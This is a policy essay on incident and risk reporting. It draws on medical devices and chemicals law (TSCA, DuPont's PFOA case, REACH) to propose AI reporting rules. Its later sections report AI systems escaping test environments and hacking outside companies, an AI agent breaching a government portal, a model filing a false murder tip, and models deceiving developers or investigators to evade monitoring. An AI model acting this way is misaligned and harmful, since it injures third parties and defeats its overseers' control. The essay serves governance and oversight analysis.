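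Other delays are harder to excuse. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because the foam inside them was breaking down. An investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA. Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to send warning letters to late reporters, follow up with enforcement, and perhaps publish a list of the worst.

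### The reports that surgeons could not find

The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a surgical stapler lock up during an operation to remove an appendix. The device cuts and seals tissue at the same time, so a failure can cause severe bleeding. Kwazneski searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none. But in a survey of leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

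The FDA had the missing reports in a database that only it could see. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that in 2016, nearly 10,000 stapler malfunction reports went into that database, while MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* counts nearly 110,000 reports from 2011 to 2018, of which more than 56,000 had not been public.

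This resulted from a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting. According to Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, from 1997 the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. It granted 108 of these exemptions. Companies still had to report deaths individually. The idea was sensible enough, since about 15 people had to review thousands of reports a month and a spreadsheet would show a sudden increase more clearly. A former official told KFF Health News that reading so many similar reports was "mind-numbing".

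But the FDA published little about the programme, and even Robert Califf, its commissioner until 2017, had not heard of it. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, one public report could cover as many as 1,175 patients with pelvic mesh implants. Anyone who calculated a reporting ratio from MAUDE would have counted those patients as one case.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released 5.7 million reports. While it held tens of thousands of unpublished reports about staplers, it had kept them in its lowest risk class, alongside tongue depressors and bandages. It moved staplers to a stricter class in 2021, after the disclosures. Manufacturers can still summarise some malfunctions each quarter, but the summaries are public and cannot cover deaths or serious injuries. Developers of popular chatbots would also have many near-identical events to report, so summaries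 would make sense for them too, if each is public and states how many events it covers.

### How registries exposed a faulty hip

A patient registry records everyone who receives a particular treatment and what happens to them afterwards, so it includes the total number of patients treated, which MAUDE lacks. Registries proved useful with the ASR, an artificial hip made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy. Its metal ball rubbed against a metal cup, releasing debris that could damage the surrounding tissue.

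Australia's national joint registry found in 2007 that DePuy's ASR hips needed replacing unusually often. DePuy stopped selling the hip there in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, when data from the registry for England and Wales showed that 12% to 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, several times the rate for conventional hips. By then about 93,000 people had received one. The United States, where the hip was also on sale, had no national joint registry.

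Some surgeons had complained earlier, but individual experience is a poor guide to a problem like this. A surgeon who has given 20 patients a hip with a 13% failure rate has about a one in four chance of seeing at most one failure. A colleague who has given 20 patients a good hip, with a 3% failure rate, has about a one in eight chance of seeing two or more. Either surgeon could easily draw the wrong conclusion, and neither would necessarily think a second operation worth reporting, since every type of hip sometimes fails.

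Registries also leave out some harms. A joint registry that counts second operations will miss a patient who lives with the pain instead of having another operation. And a registry does not help the public if its findings stay private. The FDA has let manufacturers summarise deaths recorded in registries, with up to 347 in a single filing and few details made public. Edwards Lifesciences, which reported more than 1,800 deaths of heart valve patients this way between 2016 and early 2019, told KFF Health News that the arrangement prevents duplicate reports.

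The FDA has been working since 2012 on a broader system that would search health records and insurance claims for signs of problems with devices. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024) found that the agency had only begun to build it. The FDA had struggled to get funding and to identify which patients had which device. It planned to start with surgical robots and duodenoscopes (flexible tubes for examining the gut).

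### What the reports show about AI devices

The FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 of them to MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of these reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in patient samples, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

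These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous, since they may have more users than the others, or their manufacturers may take reporting more seriously. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the staff who needed them.

Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* finds reports for only 36 of the roughly 690 devices it covers. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* looks at medical software more generally and finds that it accounts for 215 of the 5.1 million reports the FDA received from 2015 to 2019, not counting software built into other equipment. The reports cannot show whether the software is safe or its mistakes are going unnoticed.

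The reports leave out much of what an investigator would need. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. 32% gave no date, and about 73% did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI than for a surgical stapler, because an algorithm that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients.

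The categories were unreliable too. Manufacturers must classify each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Both deaths in the sample were in reports about the glucose monitor, but neither patient's family had given a reason to blame the device. In another case, heart analysis software appeared to have missed a patient's disease, and the company reported an injury. It later found that one of its analysts had made the mistake.

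### Why "malfunction" misses a slightly biased algorithm

Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The estimates are clearly too high but, as with the sepsis tool, no single patient's case would reveal the problem.

An error that affects one group of patients is even harder to find. Suppose a program that reads scans should catch 90% of cancers, and does so for most people, but catches only 85% in one ethnic group. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, 100 belong to that group.

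| | Cancers | Missed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected group | 100 | 15 | 85% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 90 | 90% |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 | 89.5% |

The overall result is almost exactly what the manufacturer promised. In the affected group, the program misses 15 cancers when it should have missed 10, but a doctor who learns of one missed cancer has no reason to call it a malfunction. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 15% miss rate and a 10% one requires about 680 confirmed cancers from each group, more than many hospitals could supply.

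Better reports of individual cases would not solve this. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts MAUDE reports into 27 broad types of problem, one of which covers all software, including AI. Finer codes would help only if a doctor noticed that something was wrong and the data included the patient's ethnicity. The FDA had removed demographic details from its public files, and agreed to restore them only after the law firm Epstein Becker Green filed a freedom of information request.

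Testing before sale does not fill the gap either, since manufacturers reported no assessment of bias for 91% of the devices in the benefit-risk study. An algorithm can also become biased later. One developed with younger patients may do worse when a hospital starts using it on older ones, and the link between symptoms and disease may change over time or differ between regions.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have retrained the software or the conditions of its use have changed. Manufacturers would also compare the software's performance across groups of patients and check whether it gives similar patients similar results. This would resemble European trend reporting, except that manufacturers would look for differences between groups as well as increases over time.

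To make these comparisons, a manufacturer needs to know which patients really had the disease. Hospitals often learn this months after the software gave its answer, and US rules require them to report only deaths and serious injuries.

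## Forcing out evidence of slow harm, as chemicals law tries to

Industrial chemicals are the closest precedent for diffuse harm from AI because they can do harm without the kind of event that prompts a medical device report, such as a missed cancer or a pump that stops. Many people take in a little of a chemical from their water, food or workplace, and some fall ill years later, but none of them can prove that the chemical was responsible.

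In the mid-2000s, the average American's blood contained about 5 parts per billion of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, according to a settlement memorandum posted by EPA (2013). The body takes more than four years to get rid of half of the chemical. People couldn't feel it, and they had no single incident to point to.

Chemicals are in some ways easier to study than chatbots, since a laboratory can test them on animals and a blood test can measure exposure. But an AI developer has logs of who used its product and for how long, while a chemical company rarely knows who has been exposed to its chemicals.

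### Accidents are a separate matter

Chemicals law has one set of rules for accidents and another for evidence that a product is harmful. In the United States, a plant must tell the Chemical Safety Board within eight hours if an accidental release kills or seriously injures someone or does at least $1 million of damage. Like the NTSB, the board investigates and makes recommendations but cannot punish. Under the EPA's Risk Management Program, plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous substances must also plan for accidents and file a five-year accident history.

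The EU's equivalent is the Seveso rules, named after an Italian town that a dioxin cloud contaminated in 1976. Member states report major accidents, including any that kill even one person, to the European Commission. They are also supposed to report near misses that hold a technical lesson for other plants.

These rules suit explosions, which are hard to miss. They don't catch a plant that leaks only what its permit allows, or a company whose product slowly poisons its customers, because neither has had an accident. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, Congress addressed part of this gap by making factories publish their routine emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory. Evidence of harm from the products themselves usually comes from studies, which the companies often hold.

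According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, manufacturers had been slow to disclose that vinyl chloride, used to make PVC plastic, was linked to a rare liver cancer in workers. Congress therefore wrote a duty to report such findings into the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976.

### What companies must tell the EPA

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They are exempt only if they know that the EPA already has the information. The EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days, up from 15 before 2003, and requires faster reporting for emergencies.

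Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that the more serious the effect, the less exposure matters. A company that finds cancer or birth defects in animals should report them even if it believes nobody is exposed to the chemical. A milder effect counts only if people could be exposed to a significant amount.

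The company must report evidence of harm even if it isn't sure the harm is real. For example, if it finds more tumours in rats exposed to a solvent than in untreated rats, it must report the result even if its toxicologists suspect that the solvent affects only rats in this way. The EPA had found that some companies were assessing all the evidence themselves, deciding that a worrying result did not matter and telling nobody. It wanted preliminary results too, and it told companies not to weigh the risk against the product's economic benefits.

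EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* counts 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025. The agency expects about 552 a year, each taking a company around 50 hours and costing about $5,000. EPA staff screen every notice to decide which chemicals need a closer look. Many companies have said they responded to their own findings by warning workers, changing labels or stopping production, so the duty to report can lead to safer products without an order from the regulator. The agency does not say how often this happens.

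Outsiders have benefited less from the notices. Companies used to keep the names of some chemicals secret, so readers could learn that a study had found a danger but not which chemical posed it. In 2011 the EPA released the names in 41 such notices (Denison, 2011, *EPA's right-to-know effort declassifies the chemicals in 42 health and safety studies*). Later the agency almost stopped publishing notices. The Intercept (2021) found that it had posted 569 in 2018 but only one since the start of 2019, while companies had sent in evidence on more than 1,200 chemicals. The agency resumed publication in 2022.

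### An amnesty for late reports

By 1991 the EPA believed that companies had reportable studies in their files. Companies complained that the size of the penalties discouraged anyone from looking. The legal maximum was $25,000 a day, so a study ten years late could in theory cost a company about $91 million.

The EPA responded with a one-time offer, the Compliance Audit Program. A company that signed up had to search its files and hand over everything reportable. It would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. The EPA warned that it would pursue violations by companies that stayed out. It later extended the October deadline to February 1992 because some companies had so many records to search (EPA 1991).

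The cap gave companies with many late studies a good reason to report them all, because after 67 human studies, or 167 others, reporting more added nothing to what a company owed. Several companies paid the full million, so each must have had at least 67 late studies.

Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies in all, and 123 companies had settled by 1996. At the current rate, the EPA would take about 18 years to receive that many notices. The agency's power to order new tests had produced far less. GAO reported in 1991 that this power had yielded results for only 22 chemicals since 1976.

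Section 8(e) had been in force for 14 years when the amnesty began, so compliance must have been poor. But the total probably overstates how much serious evidence companies had withheld. A careful lawyer will hand over a doubtful study for $6,000 when keeping it might cost millions. Some companies also said that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which the agency denied.

The total also leaves out studies that companies missed or that belonged to companies outside the programme. Hewlett-Packard searched its files around 2001, under a separate settlement that capped its penalties at $600,000, and found nine more reports that it should have made. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

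An amnesty of this kind would suit old research at AI companies, because a new reporting duty might otherwise discourage staff from reviewing it. Regulators should offer the amnesty only once, because companies that expect another will wait for it.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont was among the companies that settled under the amnesty, but it did not hand over some of its most important evidence on PFOA, which it already had at the time.

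| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1951 | DuPont begins using PFOA at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. |
| 1981 | Blood tests on pregnant workers and their babies show that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. DuPont does not tell the EPA. |
| 1987 to 1991 | DuPont learns, and repeatedly confirms, that tap water near the plant exceeds its own guideline of 1 part per billion. It does not report this either. |
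| 1996 | DuPont settles with the EPA under the amnesty. |
| 1997 | The EPA asks for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replies but leaves out the 1981 results. It also fails to report three rat studies of similar chemicals. |
| March 2001 | Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont, sends the EPA copies of the company's documents. |
| July 2004 | The EPA begins its case against DuPont. |
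| August and September 2004 | DuPont receives blood results of 16 to 128 parts per billion for 12 people living near the plant. The EPA gets them from Bilott. |
| February 2005 | DuPont settles a class action by local residents for $107.6 million. |
| December 2005 | DuPont agrees to pay the EPA $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on research and school projects. It admits no liability. |

Bilott had started with a single client, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill. DuPont had to hand over its internal files for the lawsuit, and Bilott had every reason to read them closely. In 1981, in the audit and again in 1997, the EPA had relied on DuPont to decide which documents mattered, and each time the blood results stayed in the company's files.

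Even with the documents, the EPA took more than three years to act. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, says in a press release on CSRwire, *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005), that the agency learned of the matter from the group's petition. Bilott's letter came earlier, but outside pressure may well have helped turn it into a case.

EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law. Yet the theoretical maximum for withholding the pregnancy data alone was $183.8 million, for a delay of 7,204 days, and DuPont paid less than 6% of that for all eight alleged violations. The EPA memorandum explains why the agency settled:

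- A judge might have decided that the missing data had not directly disrupted the EPA's work. The agency's policy would then have divided the penalty by 30, leaving about $6.1 million.
- DuPont could have argued that a five-year time limit applied. The EPA thought each day of silence was a new violation, but a judge who counted only the last five years would have cut the maximum to $16.6 million.
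- The EPA had issued so many letters, waivers and amendments during the amnesty that nobody could be sure whether companies still had to report contaminated water. The judge confessed to "great difficulty making sense" of the documents.

An AI statute could avoid much of this by starting the time limit only when the regulator receives the study, setting the daily penalty in advance, and limiting any amnesty to what the company hands over.

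The EPA says it received significantly more section 8(e) reports after it filed its case. It gives no figures and was defending the settlement when it wrote this, but a rise would make sense if companies had previously thought nobody was checking.

The evidence also helped lower the level of PFOA above which DuPont had to provide clean water to people near the plant. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* records that in 2002 this level was 150 parts per billion, 150 times the company's own guideline. The EPA cut it to 0.5 in 2006 and to 0.07 in 2017, partly because of information from the case.

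Nobody had yet shown whether PFOA was making the residents ill, and section 8(e) did not oblige DuPont to find out. Because of the class action, DuPont paid for a health survey of about 69,000 people, and three epidemiologists whom both sides had agreed on used it to look for links with disease. By 2012 they had reported probable links to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had promised not to dispute, in residents' later claims, that PFOA could cause the diseases the epidemiologists linked to it. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, paid about $671 million to settle roughly 3,500 claims.

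The EPA's own attempt to fund research through the settlement was less successful. DuPont was to spend $5 million over three years testing whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. The laboratory struggled to characterise the chemicals, and in 2013 the last $1.5 million was spent on instruments for two universities.

This case and the amnesty together are strong evidence that a reporting duty works badly when the regulator sees only what the company chooses to send, although one notorious case cannot show how often companies break the rule. An inspector or an opponent in court has to be able to search the company's files.

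### Companies with nothing to report

DuPont would not have broken the law if it had never tested anybody's blood. GAO noted in 2005 that TSCA did not require companies to test a new chemical before submitting it for review unless the EPA had written a specific rule, and that companies generally did not do so voluntarily. About half of new chemicals reached the EPA without any toxicity data, according to *TSCA and the Future of Chemical Regulation* (Bergeson, Campbell and Rothenberg, 2000).

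Industry had a serious argument against compulsory tests. A basic set cost $175,000 to $200,000, and a trade association told Congress in 1994 that this would drive small makers of specialised chemicals out of business. But without compulsory tests, section 8(e) has little effect on such firms. The EPA expects only about 35 companies to file notices each year, nearly all of them large or medium-sized, mainly because bigger companies can afford toxicity tests. It describes the burden on most small firms as "effectively zero".

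The EPA could order tests of a chemical only after showing that it might be dangerous or that people were heavily exposed to it. Campaigners quoted by Bergeson and colleagues called this a Catch-22, because the agency needed data to demand data. Companies had little reason to supply the data while their chemicals stayed legal without it. Karkkainen adds in *Framing Rules* that companies have reason to avoid new research even after a rule is in place, because the findings might reopen the question and lead to further costs.

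Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, the EPA can demand tests by a simple order and must reach a conclusion about the risk of each new chemical before a company may start making it.

### No data, no market

The EU went further with REACH, a regulation that took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. It may not sell the substance without registering it, under the regulation's principle of "no data, no market". The company must also update its registration when it learns of new risks, a rough counterpart to section 8(e).

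The amount of data each company must provide depends on how much of the substance it makes or imports. Each higher quantity band adds to the requirements of the one below.

| Tonnes a year | Main health and environmental data |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Irritation, allergy, damage to genes in cells, short-term poisoning, basic effects on water life |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, a first screen for harm to reproduction, and a safety assessment |
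| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, effects on fetuses, long-term effects on water life |
| More than 1,000 | Fuller studies of reproduction and development, and sometimes of cancer |

Companies can often submit less data for older chemicals in the lowest band. They must propose the more demanding studies to ECHA and wait for approval before running them, partly to avoid needless animal experiments. Companies that register the same substance share the data and the cost, which helps small firms somewhat.

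REACH moves the burden of producing evidence from the regulator to the company, but it moves the burden of proving harm only in part. Companies must apply for permission to keep using substances on a special list of the most worrying ones. To restrict any other registered chemical, the authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk.

Data quality has been a persistent problem. ECHA issues a registration number once a file is complete, and under the regulation it does not judge whether the data are adequate at that stage. A company can also leave out a test by arguing that results for a similar chemical make the test unnecessary. German government agencies examined the files for about 1,800 substances in the top band and reported in 2018 that about a third failed at least one of the requirements they had checked. ECHA often demands more data after its own detailed checks, but it picks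 files that look weak, so the German figure is a better guide to the whole band.

ECHA originally had to check at least 5% of the files in each band. The EU raised this to 20% in 2020, and by the end of 2023 the agency had checked about a fifth of full registrations. More checks may still not give companies enough reason to do the work the first time. Suppose a missing study costs 500,000 euros, and a company that gets caught only has to carry it out. With a 20% chance of a check, leaving the study out costs the company 100,000 euros on average. A fine on top of the study would have to exceed 2 million euros to make doing the study at the start cheaper, or 9.5 million if ECHA checked only 5% of files. REACH leaves fines to the member states.

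### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The wording of section 8(e) has not changed, but the EPA is rewriting its guidance, which is more than 20 years old, and planned to publish a draft for comment in 2026. Companies use the guidance to decide what to report, although only the duty itself is binding. In November 2025 the agency also proposed to narrow a separate rule that requires companies to report what they know about PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. Importers of finished products containing PFAS would no longer have to report.

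Industry wants Congress to amend TSCA again. Engler (2026), a former EPA chemist who now works for a firm that advises chemical companies, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the firm's clients had struggled for years with reviews of new chemicals.

Accident rules are loosening too. In March 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider a 2024 rule that, among other things, strengthened independent audits after accidents and gave workers an anonymous way to report hazards. In its 2026 budget, the White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board.

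The European Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025. In September its internal review board rejected the analysis supporting the plan, and the Commission missed the date.

### Reporting studies of AI

An AI law could copy section 8(e) and make developers report studies as well as incidents. The duty would cover experiments on users, surveys and analyses of logs, including unfinished ones. OpenAI chose to publish the four-week study in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier. Under this duty, a developer that wanted to keep such a result private would have to send it to the regulator, even though no incident had occurred and the study could not prove the cause.

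The EPA's definition of a substantial risk would need adjusting, because a developer could say that a rise in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations is not serious enough to report, however many people use the product. The rule should let a large number of affected people make up for a small effect.

A regulator would also need to know which studies exist. Under section 8(d) of TSCA, companies that make certain chemicals must hand over their unpublished health studies and list those in progress. A similar list for AI would make it harder to abandon a study quietly when the early results look bad. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that Meta called off further work after a 2020 experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. If the study had been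 on a regulator's list, officials could have asked for the results and judged the method themselves.

But a duty to report can discourage research, and this one would fall mainly on the developers that do the most research. Regulators could follow REACH and pair it with a duty to study harms, one that grows with the number of users. A developer with 1 million users might have to survey them, and one with 100 million might have to run a randomised trial. This would be fairer than imposing the whole cost at a single threshold.

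Regulators would have to check AI developers' studies much faster than the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has checked those on chemicals. ECHA took about 15 years to check a fifth of its registrations, and most of those chemicals were still on sale by then. An AI model may be withdrawn within a year or two, and it would then be too late to make its developer repeat a bad study.

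## Deciding what AI developers must report

Section 8(e) of TSCA makes companies report evidence of risk even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas AI laws mostly make developers report events. What regulators learn about AI therefore depends heavily on which events the law lists and who has to notice them.

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must already have occurred, how the law enforces reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal affects all the others. Aviation reporting systems are meant to help people learn from mistakes, so they collect huge numbers of candid reports about small ones. A prosecutor needs fewer reports, but they must include names and proof. California's lawmakers mainly wanted an early warning of disasters,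 so developers there report to the Office of Emergency Services.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines and other details.

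Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, including software that screens job applicants. In May 2026, the European Parliament and member states agreed to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI models. Some older laws apply even though they were not written for AI. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data.

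Three states have gone further. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both laws define an incident in essentially the same way as California's.

In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test AI agents. That month, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

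### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got out of the test environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and told the AI Office. It later published a technical report and let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate.

In the second, smaller incident, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the department's system marked the tip as spam and no homicide investigator received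 it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

### Which events count

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

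California's list is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

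A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify, because the developer had not lost control of the model.

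Under the federal guidance, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set, even if no harm results. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the guidance does not treat the result as primarily a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

A narrow list is cheap to comply with and lets officials give each report their full attention. But the people who write it have to predict what will go wrong, and the main reason to collect reports is that nobody can. Gailmard and colleagues think a government can start with a modest system and expand it as it learns. That works only if someone can change the list without a new statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of the models and developers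 it covers, but only the legislature can make them. The annual review does not include the definition of an incident. In New York, a new office within the state's financial regulator can make rules itself, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Whether near misses count

The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. California covers only near misses in which a model deceives its developer. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes actual harm, though a company that follows the Code of Practice should mention related near misses when it reports one.

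The case for including near misses is strong in AI because the same model may run in thousands of places and fail the same way in each. The Hugging Face incident seems to have had an early warning. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) says outside experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May but let the training run continue. A report then could have prompted questions two months before anyone else's systems were involved.

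The drawback is that identifying a near miss requires judgement. A death is easy to establish, but engineers may disagree about whether an agent that tried and failed to enter a restricted system would have done damage had it succeeded. A company that wants to report little can always decide that the risk was not foreseeable. The guidance advises developers to set clear criteria and severity scores in advance, which would at least let an auditor check the company's reports against its own rules.

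### Who reports

AI laws put the main duty to report on developers because they know their models best. California's law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty for failing to report.

A developer often cannot see incidents that its customers see. Under the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer and then the authorities, much as American hospitals must tell manufacturers about injuries. California places no similar duty on companies that use AI systems. Members of the public can send reports there, but the Office of Emergency Services only "may" review them, while it must review reports from developers.

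Testing creates another gap in reporting. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google waited almost two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked. The laboratory and Google could each have assumed that the other would report it. A rule can avoid this by making both responsible until one of them files a report. The United States has not yet settled who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work.

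Employees are another source of reports. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response. These rules address the fear of being fired, which a pilot's immunity would not. But they don't cover a product engineer who notices that heavy users are becoming isolated.

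### How soon

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. In California and New York, a developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act normally allows 15 days, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread breach of fundamental rights or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice has similar limits for general-purpose models and also sets a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

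A short deadline helps if other people need to protect themselves. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and later apologised for finishing its own investigation first. But early reports are often wrong, so all these laws let developers send a first report and correct or complete it later.

The Philadelphia tip shows how little a reporting deadline can do if it runs from discovery. If the tip had counted as an incident, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 1 October and the 15-day deadline on 13 October. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, so it would have missed the first and met the second. But the call came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic didn't notice anything for the first 72 of those days. Neither deadline would have shortened that delay, and such deadlines may even reward a company for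 looking less often. A rule could instead give developers a fixed time, such as a week, to review the logs of every test that gives a model access to the internet.

### Who receives the report

NASA can promise confidentiality to pilots who report to it because it does not punish anyone. AI developers have no such agency to report to. California's Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may pass reports to other state agencies and to the federal government, and the attorney general also sues developers under SB 53. The New York office that receives reports may likewise send them to the state attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

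A regulator with enforcement powers can demand more information and make a company act. In the EU, the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, which NASA could not have done. But Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing or prosecuting the company. One solution is for the company to send the bare facts to the regulator and the detailed account of causes to a separate body that cannot use it for enforcement.

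Developers need to notify the victims as well. OpenAI's message to Australia went to a general public inbox. The federal guidance treats contact with affected parties, notice to the government and publication as three separate practices. It also advises developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

### What evidence to keep, and who investigates

According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. California's must cover the same items. A developer could provide all of this in a few sentences. California's SB 53 does not require developers to find out why the incident happened or to keep the logs that would show the cause.

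The federal guidance is far more demanding. Hoefer says it calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the agents resume work. Article 73 requires the developer to investigate and, until it has told the authorities, forbids it to alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. Under the Code of Practice, developers keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

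Keeping all logs forever would be expensive, and keeping those of real users would also put their privacy at risk. Test logs pose less of a privacy risk because they contain few private conversations. A rule could therefore require developers to keep test logs for a long time and logs of ordinary use for a shorter time. Once somebody reports a problem, developers could be ordered to preserve the logs of ordinary use as well.

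Logs matter more for AI than for a pump or an aircraft, because investigators cannot rely on the model's own answers. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

Developers usually investigate their own incidents. They have the expertise and access to do so, but they also have a reason to stop when the findings become embarrassing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was independent but voluntary, so OpenAI could have refused it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says such investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

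### Who may read the result

The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law, reasoning that releasing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary without names. New York's summaries will start in 2028. Fischer and Presta say that no AI agent's escape has clearly met California's threshold, so California's first summary may contain almost nothing.

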